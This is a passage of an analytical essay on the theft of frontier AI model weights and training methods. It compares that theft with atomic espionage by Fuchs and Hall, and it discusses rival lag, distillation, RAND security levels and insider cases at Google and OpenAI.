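Copies of a model can also run on scattered hardware. The chips that train a leading model have to work closely together, but each copy of a one-terabyte model needs only a single server. A few hundred smuggled chips in each of two cities would be nearly as useful for this purpose as the same total in one building.

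Estimates of raw computing power may also exaggerate how far behind China will be. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Memory determines how many copies of a model will fit, so Huawei's 2028 output could hold perhaps a tenth as many copies as Nvidia's. But those copies would run more slowly, and each would probably handle fewer requests.

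American compute is also divided among competing companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and they use much of it for their customers. The developer that lost the model would control only part of the American total, while a government that had stolen it could order several companies to run it. The American advantage in practice could therefore be well below seven to one, at least until American companies or their government responded. It would probably not disappear, because single American sites are so large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger centre, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, has only 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That puts Colossus 2 at more than a million H100-equivalents, over half of the table's figure for all of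 China.

The leader's advantage in chips is likely to matter most in a long contest to automate research or the economy, where the benefits of running more copies and more experiments accumulate. It offers little protection against a state that wants to use a stolen model to break into networks or analyse intelligence, since even 1 percent of China's chips could run about 2,000 copies. China could free those chips without giving up much, because the stolen model could replace weaker Chinese models already running on them.

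## How long do stolen weights stay valuable, and are stolen methods worth more?

A bomb built from the design that Klaus Fuchs described in 1945 would still destroy a city today, even though later weapons are smaller and more powerful. A stolen AI model also keeps working, but much of its value depends on what other models can do. Once the thief has built or can download an equally good model, the stolen copy adds little.

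Leaked material stays valuable for as long as its recipient could not have obtained the same thing another way. The Nth Country Experiment showed in the 1960s that the bomb design had lost this value too, but that took about twenty years, whereas rivals usually catch up with a leading AI model in less than one.

### A worked example

Suppose a rival, at its present pace, would need eight months to build a model as good as the leading developer's current one. If it steals that model today, it has something better than its own for at most eight months, because by then it would have built an equally good model itself.

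If the stolen model also makes the rival's research 1.5 times as fast, work that would have taken eight months takes 8 ÷ 1.5, or about 5.3 months. In general, the shelf life equals the rival's lag divided by the speed-up. The last column of the table uses the fivefold speed-up from Banerjee's hypothetical case.

| Rival's lag | No speed-up | Half as fast again | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
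| 4 months | 4 months | 2.7 months | 0.8 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 1.6 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 9.3 months | 2.8 months |

The more a stolen model helps a rival's research, the sooner the rival stops needing it. A stolen model can therefore bring a large gain even if it is useful only briefly. In the main example, the rival reaches the leader's old level 2.7 months early, and it keeps that gain after it stops using the stolen model.

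The rival does not necessarily catch up, because the leader has the same model. If the leader gets the same speed-up, it also does eight months' worth of ordinary work in those 5.3 months, so the rival is as far behind as it was on the day of the theft. Without the theft, the gap would have grown to 10.7 months' worth of work. The rival would have to use the model better than the leader does to overtake it, which could happen if the leader held back out of caution.

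Several of the example's assumptions probably overstate how much the thief gains. Getting an unfamiliar model to run can take weeks or months, and a rival short of chips for experiments will speed up less. The rival's own model may also already be helping with its research. If that model speeds up the work 1.3 times and the stolen one 1.5 times, switching makes research only about 15 percent faster, and the rival needs 6.9 months to reach the leader's old level.

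Other assumptions in the example could make its estimate of the shelf life too short. It treats the stolen model as fixed, but a thief can train it further. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it had kept the previous version's base model and that every gain came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A rival that improved a stolen base model this way could keep it ahead of the rival's own models for longer than eight months. The example also assumes the rival would have kept up its pace without the theft, which may not be true if the rival depends on foreign chips or on learning from foreign models.

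Criminals, or any small group that doesn't train models, can download an open-weight model instead of stealing one. How long stolen weights stay valuable to them therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail the best secret ones.

### How far behind are the rivals?

Eight months is a realistic lag for a Chinese company. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months, according to CFR. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

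The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of results from 17 tests, puts open-weight models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, on purpose or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide.

Press reports from the second half of 2026 show how much this matters. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models on a test of building web pages and other user-facing software. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap in October was about 3 percent, the smallest on record. By December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked only twelfth on an index run by the testing firm Artificial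 Analysis, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

The Kimi model ranked lower because Artificial Analysis had revised its index in late October. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") (Qi, 2026) explains that the revision added real software engineering, research tasks and more private questions. The same model had ranked fourth on the old version. Nobody can convert points or percentages directly into months of lag, but the drop fits the pattern that Chinese models do worse on private and more demanding tests.

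Banerjee argues that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, stealing a leading model is not worth much. If they are four to ten months behind, the theft is worth more, though the advantage is still brief by the standards of the 1940s. The Decoder cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Someone who steals a model just after a big advance therefore gets much more than the average suggests.

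### How long Mythos Preview's hacking ability stayed exclusive

Claude Mythos Preview was an advance of that kind. In April 2026 Anthropic judged it so good at hacking that it gave the model only to selected organisations, to use in securing their software. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them measuring how well a model exploits software flaws, and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend.

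GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's main competitor OpenAI, also appeared in April. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by UK AISI, the British institute that built the Zero Energy network, counts both models among the largest jumps the institute has seen. The public had to wait until June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards.

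People who wanted the ability without safeguards waited longer. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. Anyone could download K3 from 27 July, so a model without effective safeguards could occasionally complete the attack less than four months after Mythos Preview appeared.

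K3 was much further behind at exploiting individual flaws. In a test with 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, it never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

GLM-5.3 came closer a few weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a broader set of tests, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed it six to seven months behind the frontier in October, when it was still the best open-weight model for hacking. Since it was released in August, it matched the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Nobody relying on downloaded models had therefore matched Mythos Preview's overall ability after six months.

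It could take much longer than that. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, and open-weight models follow the trend with a delay of four to seven months, they would match it 11 to 14 months after April 2026. The British institute cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump. They may be dangerous without repeating all of it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

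A stolen model's hacking ability also loses value because defenders can use the same model to find and repair software flaws, which has no parallel with bombs. Anthropic's restricted release gave organisations time to do this. A stolen copy is therefore most useful in the first weeks, before the repairs, and against organisations that had no access to the original.

### Models that companies have not released

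All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but a thief would probably prefer one the developer has kept to itself. Tech Jacks Solutions, summarising Epoch AI's work, points out that the real lag may exceed four months because companies keep their most advanced models out of the comparison. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

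Nobody outside the companies has published a measurement of this difference. Anthropic took two months to put a model similar to Mythos Preview on general sale, which suggests that the difference can be at least that long. If the leader's secret model were three months ahead of its public one, the rival in the example would be 11 months behind the secret model, and the shelf life would rise to 11 months, or 7.3 with the speed-up. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, which would offset part of the increase.

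### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The speed-up in the example is much less certain than the lag. Google DeepMind gave two different accounts of its progress within two months. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the trend, which the company credited to more compute and investment in its organisation.

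On 29 November, The News International published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both accounts could be true. Google released stronger models between the two, and these may have helped more. AI could also contribute a great deal without speeding up progress, if progress would otherwise have slowed. But the October account rested on measurements, while the November one was a remark by an executive whose company had just released several models. A speed-up of half is possible, but Google's published figures do not show one.

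A thief would probably get less of a speed-up from the model than the developer, whose staff have built their tools and working habits around it. If the thief's speed-up were negligible, the stolen model would stay valuable for the full eight months but would not bring the rival's next model forward.

### What rivals can already learn by distillation

A rival can get part of the same gain without stealing anything by training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation. The original technique used the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible output (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). Companies now often collect ordinary answers instead, or have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. Distillation is also common in the United States. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled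 OpenAI's models to at least some extent.

American companies object mainly to the scale of Chinese companies' distillation and to the false accounts they allegedly use. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax among them. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the agencies accepted distillation as a legitimate research technique. CyberScoop reports that they also considered it a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

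China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and said American firms had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

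Sokhansanj, who writes about AI law, partly supports the Chinese position. Under American law, a company has no copyright in text its model writes without enough human authorship, and answers any customer can get are hardly trade secrets. But creating false accounts to get around a ban could break the US law against computer misuse. The law is much clearer on copying a secret weight file.

How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is also disputed. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and another committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models. Sokhansanj doubts that anyone knows enough to say so. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges that Anthropic counted and DeepSeek for only 150,000, yet DeepSeek makes some of China's best models.

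That comparison covers only one American company's models, which weakens it. Just Security notes that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. A review for the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) concluded that DeepSeek had probably used distillation and probably had not stolen weights.

Distillation may transfer some abilities poorly. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploiting software flaws. If so, one reason may be that American companies block many requests for help with hacking, which leaves a distiller few good answers to learn from. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models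 may not hold up over time.

Distillation lowers the value of stealing a model that is already on sale, since a rival can pick up part of its ability as a customer, but it doesn't lower the value of stealing an unreleased model. Stopping distillation would therefore make a leak more valuable. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind, partly because of the American crackdown on distillation. According to Axios, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. Rivals would then have no answers from those models to learn from, and the lag in the worked example could grow well beyond eight months.

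A theft would also make distillation work better. Whoever holds the weights can generate as many answers as their chips allow, without an account that the developer could ban. They can also see the model's full reasoning and the output probabilities that the original distillation technique used. Sokhansanj finds no evidence that distillers get either of these now. A rival could use this material to train its own next model, so it would keep some of the benefit after the stolen model became outdated.

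### Why methods are closer to a bomb design

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares stolen weights with stolen methods for training a model, improving it afterwards, and running it well. It extends RAND's earlier work on protecting weights and draws on the judgement of 20 experts. Stolen weights give the thief one working model, but a stolen method can be used in one model after another, which the paper calls a "generative advantage".

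Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind those people prefer. Someone who stole this technique before its inventors published it could have made every language model they trained afterward much more useful, though the theft would not have given them a model to use.

The thief also needs enough compute, data and engineers to use a stolen method. In this respect, a method resembles the implosion design much more than a weight file does. A company without a large data centre cannot do much with a new way of training large models, just as Fuchs's papers were of little use without reactors and factories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the company could still sell the method to someone able to use it.

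Methods and bomb designs can both be valuable even when they are very short. The experts discussed ideas that someone could explain in a half-hour call, and the value of knowing what does not work. The most useful thing the Soviets learned from Fuchs and Hall was probably that a plutonium gun would fizzle. Similarly, a rival can save months of experiments by learning that a promising approach to training has already failed.

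Training methods are less like atomic secrets in how long they stay valuable. A method stops being an advantage when a better one replaces it or when others discover or publish it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, that can take anywhere from weeks to years. Competitors can sometimes also tell from a product that a method works and try to reproduce it, as they could once companies began selling models that reason at length before answering. The bombing of Hiroshima similarly showed the Soviets that a bomb was possible.

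Past progress gives a rough idea of what stolen methods are worth. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were eight months behind would gain about as much from stealing all of the leader's methods as from doubling its training compute. That is a large gain, but it would not make up for a severe shortage of chips, because a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would need methods more than two years ahead of the leader's to match its performance.

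Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a case where methods made up for a shortage of hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests, although DeepSeek trained them with about a tenth of the compute and budget. DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million on V3's final training run. But analysts estimate that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, so even this case involved a lot of hardware.

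### If scale drives progress

Some writers argued in 2021 that spying on AI research would matter little if progress came mainly from scale. According to the scaling hypothesis, developers can build far more capable AI with existing techniques, just by making neural networks large enough. If that is right, AI has no secret comparable to implosion. A spy at the leading company would report that it was using more chips, but its rivals would already know this and could not easily match it.

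The figures in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest this is only partly right. Better methods have had the same effect as roughly tripling compute every year, while the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for roughly two fifths of the combined growth. Scaling up also requires its own methods, such as ways to prepare enormous amounts of data and keep many thousands of chips working together. Spies passed on both the Oak Ridge plant designs and the idea of implosion, and these methods are closer to the plant designs.

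If a model's quality comes mostly from the compute used to train it, a thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of that compute without paying for it. The more progress depends on scale, the more valuable stolen weights become compared with stolen methods.

### Research judgement

Even a complete set of the leader's methods would leave out the judgement that produced them. AI researchers must decide which ideas are worth an expensive experiment, which data to train on, and when to abandon an approach. They learn much of this by working with experienced colleagues, as did the weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed. A thief with last month's methods may therefore not know what the leader's researchers would try next.

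How much this holds a rival back depends on how good its researchers are. The Soviet Union made good use of stolen designs because it already had strong physicists, and DeepSeek's record suggests that the best Chinese developers have good judgement. They can also improve that judgement faster than bomb designers could, because they can try many ideas on a small model in days. But some choices show their effect only in a full-sized model, and a company that can afford only a few large training runs has few chances to learn from them.

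A rival that already trains models close to the frontier would probably gain more over several years from stealing the leader's methods than from stealing any one model's weights, provided the leader does not publish those methods and the rival would not soon have found them itself. Almost everyone else would gain more from the weights, because they lack the means to train a leading model.

That difference would shrink if models became good enough to direct research themselves. Their weights would then contain some of the judgement, so a thief who copied them would also get part of the ability to build the models' successors. The rival in the worked example would still replace the stolen model within months, but it would have used that model to choose its experiments as well as run them.

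## How much could one insider take?

Ted Hall offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1944. The most useful thing he passed on, that a plutonium bomb needs implosion, fits in one sentence, so no guard could have found it by searching him. But nobody could have carried off the reactors at Hanford. AI companies also have some secrets that an insider could easily remember, along with others that nobody could memorise.

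### Ideas, plants and files

A rough calculation shows how much these secrets differ in size, assuming 500 words a page, 150 spoken words a minute and six characters a word. Drawings would take up more space.

| Material | Size | Could one person memorise it? | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training method explained in a half-hour call | 27 kilobytes | Yes | Chips, data and engineers |
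| The 2,000 pages that a Google engineer copied | 6 megabytes | Only the main points | Factories to make the chips, and a data centre |
| The 10,000 pages that reached Moscow | 30 megabytes | Only the main points | Uranium, reactors, plants and skill |
| The weights of Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | No | Chips and engineers |

K3's weights take up about 52,000 times as much space as everything the atomic spies sent. Printed at the same density, they would fill about 520 million pages.

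An ordinary hard drive can hold a model's weights, so their size does little to prevent theft. They are better protected by existing only on computers, because a company can decide which staff may read the file and record each time someone does. It doesn't have this control over what an engineer remembers.

An idea can also be useful when only part of it leaks. The Soviets gained a great deal from just the warning about the plutonium gun, but half of a model's layers would be nearly useless without the other half.

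When engineers change jobs, they also take along what they know about training models, whereas they would have to take a weight file deliberately. The law forbids them to hand over a former employer's trade secrets, but it is often hard to tell those secrets from ordinary experience.

The atomic secret was therefore easier to leak than weights are, although whoever receives leaked weights gets something that already works. An AI company's methods are probably about as easy to leak as the idea of implosion was.

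### How the Manhattan Project guarded its secrets

At its peak the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers. Known Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 percent of them. Wellerstein argues that the project's security officers achieved two of their three aims. They kept out enemy spies, and they stopped the project's own scientists, American politicians and the public from learning what it was doing as a whole. They failed to keep out spies from allies such as the Soviet Union.

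Dividing up the work did limit what most spies could give away. Russell McNutt passed on plant designs, and David Greenglass described parts of the bomb. Fuchs and Hall both worked at Los Alamos, where the division was much looser because scientists had to fit the pieces together. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium at which people from different groups discussed each other's problems.

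General Groves also had domestic reasons for secrecy. He feared that Congress would cut off the money if it learned how much he was spending, or would put the project's leaders through hostile investigations after the war. When Congress held hearings on atomic spying, he argued that his officers had concentrated much more on leaks and indiscretions than on finding disloyal staff. Officers listening for careless talk had little reason to notice someone as discreet as Fuchs. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job of detecting spies but were hostile to each other.

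Above all, the project needed physicists. Many of the best sympathised with the Soviet Union, and excluding them would have slowed the work in the middle of a war. Fuchs had fled Germany because the Gestapo wanted him for his Communist Party activism. Hall was a communist and had been a labour organiser at college. He made his offer to a Soviet representative in New York while on leave, so AI Frontiers exaggerates in describing the staff of Los Alamos as completely cut off from the outside world.

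AI companies face a similar choice between talent and caution. Nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, according to a measure AI Frontiers cites that is based on where researchers took their first degrees. A company that turned them away would lose much of the talent it needs, and the policy could also backfire. During the Cold War the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. Screening by nationality would also have missed Hall, who was American.

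### How investigators found Fuchs and Hall

Investigators identified both men after the war from Soviet intelligence cables that American codebreakers had decrypted in the Venona project. The cables referred to spies by cover names. In 1949 British and American investigators matched details about a source first called "Rest" and later "Charles" to Fuchs's career.

By then Fuchs was back in Britain, at Harwell. MI5, the British security service, could not tell him how it knew. Its interrogator, James Skardon, said only that it was certain, and led Fuchs to believe he could keep his job if he confessed. Fuchs denied everything at first, then confessed early in 1950. He had been spying for about eight years, and more than four had passed since he described the plutonium bomb.

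Hall did not confess when investigators questioned him. To prosecute him, the US government would have had to reveal that it could read Soviet messages, so it let him go. The public learned what he had done when the government declassified the messages in 1995.

Both discoveries depended on a weakness in Soviet codes, and neither began with the guards or security officers at Los Alamos. Without that weakness, the two men might never have been discovered.

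A spy inside an AI company can pass on each new method, and perhaps each new model, until someone notices. That steady supply would be worth far more than one stolen model, which would be long out of date if the company took four years to find the leaker. Catching a leaker early therefore limits the damage, even though the company can't get the first copy back.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND drew up a scale of security levels for protecting model weights, after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Each level includes the requirements of all the levels below it.

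| Level | Whom it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

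Insiders first appear at level 3 of RAND's security scale. A level 2 company has up-to-date software, trained staff and guarded data centres, but RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks it still faces. The experts broadly agreed that companies should put significant effort into reducing that risk.

To reach level 3, a company cuts the number of people with access to the weights. Authorised staff work through software that makes the model hard to copy. The company also monitors for unusual activity, requires more than one person to approve sensitive access, and pays outside specialists to test its defences, including those against its own employees.

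Sella Nevo, who led the study, told AI Frontiers that most work at a lab does not require anyone to read the full weights directly. If he is right, the strictest rules would affect only small groups. The US National Security Agency adopted a similar rule after Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave its documents to journalists in 2013, requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks.

The experts disagreed about how far companies should cut access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to a few dozen or fewer. Others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

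An employee working with a foreign intelligence service is harder to stop than one acting out of resentment, because the service can provide money, equipment and experience. RAND designed level 4 to withstand organisations that can mount more than a hundred operations a year. It judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

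The experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Those judgements are more than two years old, and both the companies and their attackers have had time to improve.

In October 2026, after dismissing an engineer whom prosecutors accuse of bugging its offices, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The statement covered only him, and the FBI was still investigating. OpenAI did not claim that it could stop a skilled insider or a determined state. Researchers concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access (DiMolfetta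 and Croxton, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, 2026).

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of its confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's own AI chips, a network card that lets its machines exchange data quickly, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, does not list model weights among the trade secrets.

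These documents were more like McNutt's plant designs than a weight file, because anyone who received them would still have had to get the chips made and build the data centre. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another.

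In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related charges of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft counts stand but threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

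On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, as Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports. Ding is appealing. The US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

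It is unclear whether anyone in China gained from the documents. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury still convicted Ding of theft.

### What prosecutors allege at OpenAI

The OpenAI case has not come to trial, so all claims about the engineer's conduct and motives are still allegations. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, had worked at the company since July 2025. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room he was not authorized to use, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it had used its own models to work out where the device came from.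 The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October.

Meetings in that room often covered proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and the company's dealings with governments. In November, prosecutors said investigators had found dozens of recordings, many of which may contain trade secrets. They also said Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts of some of the recordings, sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

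Prosecutors say the former OpenAI worker accused of bugging a conference room was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. They set this out in October without saying what he meant to do with the recordings. His lawyers say he had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and then return to California, and that he was about to become an American citizen. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports both accounts. A court released him on a $1 million bond around Thanksgiving, and in early December prosecutors were trying to have him jailed again.

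He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that he obtained a trade secret. If their account is right, he was collecting conversations, the easiest form in which to take a training method. But executives may say more about contracts and strategy than about how to train a model, so the recordings could be more useful to a competitor's managers than to its engineers.

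### Has an insider taken a closed model's weights?

Prosecutors have not alleged in either case that the accused took weights. The Mistral leak comes closer, but the person responsible worked for a customer and so was an insider only in a loose sense. LLaMA was even less closed, because Meta was already sharing it with researchers. Neither leak is known to have involved a developer's own employee taking the weights of a closed frontier model.

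RAND's count of leaked models dates from 2024, and even a complete list of public cases would be a poor guide to what has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. In 1948, only Soviet intelligence and its helpers knew about Fuchs's spying. Companies may also fail to discover a theft, or may choose not to disclose it.

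### Would the leaker be alone?

Fuchs and Hall each chose to spy, but both had help. Fuchs made contact with Soviet intelligence through a leader of the German Communist Party in exile. In America a courier, Harry Gold, collected his material, and his sister Kristel helped the two men keep in touch. Hall's college friend Saville Sax carried information for him. Greenglass worked with his sister and her husband, Ethel and Julius Rosenberg. Soviet officers ran the couriers, and scientists in Moscow had to check and use the material they delivered.

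The officers also made it harder for spies to stop by paying even those who had volunteered out of conviction, since anyone who had taken money faced a heavier penalty if he confessed. Family ties may have had a similar effect.

Ding seems to have had much less help. The judge called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A lone employee could copy thousands of pages over most of a year, but Ding did not have the organisation needed to turn them into a supercomputer.

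An insider might decide to leak a set of weights alone, and perhaps take the file alone, but would depend on other people to deliver and use it, just as Fuchs depended on others. If the company requires two people to approve access, a single dishonest employee may not get far. A government that receives the file needs engineers to run it and a supply of chips.

Motive could affect how much help a leaker needs. Most of the atomic spies acted from political conviction, and few people would have risked execution or decades in prison for money alone. Ding's sentence of less than a year suggests that the punishment can be much lighter for leaking from an AI company, so money may tempt more people. Loyalty to a home country could also lead an employee to spy, as it led A. Q. Khan to work on Pakistan's bomb.

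Other leakers might object to secrecy itself. Some programmers believe all software should be open, and someone who leaked weights for that reason would want everyone to have them. That person wouldn't need a courier, a handler or a foreign government, because strangers would get the model running, as they did within about a week of the LLaMA leak.

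## Who gains power when weights go to one rival, and who when they go to everyone?

A programmer might publish a model's weights because he thinks all software should be open, while a spy might give them to one government. Both may also object to a single company or country having the model alone. Ted Hall said he contacted the Soviet Union because he didn't want one country to have the atomic bomb alone. Whether his reasoning applies to AI depends on who receives the weights.

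### Hall's reasons, in 1944 and in the 1990s

In 1997, Hall wrote two statements for Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who wrote the book *Bombshell* about him. He said that in 1944 he had worried about an American monopoly of atomic weapons "if there should be a postwar depression", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*. He did not admit to any particular act of espionage. A year later, in an interview for CNN's series *Cold War*, he said outright that he had given the Russians atomic secrets because a monopoly could turn one nation into a menace, as Nazi Germany had become.

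Sergei Kurnakov, the Soviet officer who met Hall in New York in 1944, recorded a different emphasis in a report quoted in *Spies*, by Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev. When Kurnakov asked Hall why he was offering American secrets, Hall answered that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon. He argued that since nobody could take it away from other countries, the Soviets should at least keep up with the work, so that nobody could blackmail them at the peace conference.

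Hall feared what one country might do with the bomb in both the 1940s and the 1990s. But in Kurnakov's account he trusted the Soviet Union in particular, while his later statements would justify arming any strong rival. Neither account is neutral, because Kurnakov had a reason to make his recruit sound loyal, and by the 1990s Hall had a reason to play down his old loyalties. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Times (1997) describes the Hall of 1944 as a Communist, which fits Kurnakov's version. Hall conceded in 1997 that he had been wrong about the nature of the Soviet state.

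Hall also wrote that he had meant only to tell a Soviet agent that the bomb project existed. Moscow already knew that. The Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook #1*, a translation of notes that Vassiliev took from KGB files, records that by late March 1944 Fuchs had handed over 50 pages at a single meeting. Hall could not have known this. He went on to describe implosion, which was far more than he says he intended to reveal.

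### What the Soviet bomb changed

The monopoly that worried Hall would have ended without him. In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by a group of physicists in Chicago, warned the US government that it could not keep its discoveries secret indefinitely and should expect an arms race. If the report was right, the spies affected only when the monopoly ended.

The physicist Herbert York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that many people in the West already saw a single aggressive alliance stretching across Eurasia when the Soviets tested their bomb. The Communists had carried out a coup in Czechoslovakia in 1948 and then won the civil war in China. At the end of January 1950, after the Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to proceed. The American stockpile grew from roughly 170 bombs at the end of 1949 to more than 800 three years later. Some of that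 growth would have happened anyway, but breaking the American monopoly did not make the Americans disarm.

The most serious accusation against the spies is that they helped to cause the Korean War. Judge Irving Kaufman made it when he sentenced Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death in April 1951. North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin in 1949 to support an invasion of the South. Stalin refused, but he changed his mind early in 1950, and North Korea invaded on 25 June. According to a Soviet record of their talks in Moscow in April 1950, Stalin told Kim that the Americans were now less likely to intervene, partly because the Soviet Union had the bomb.

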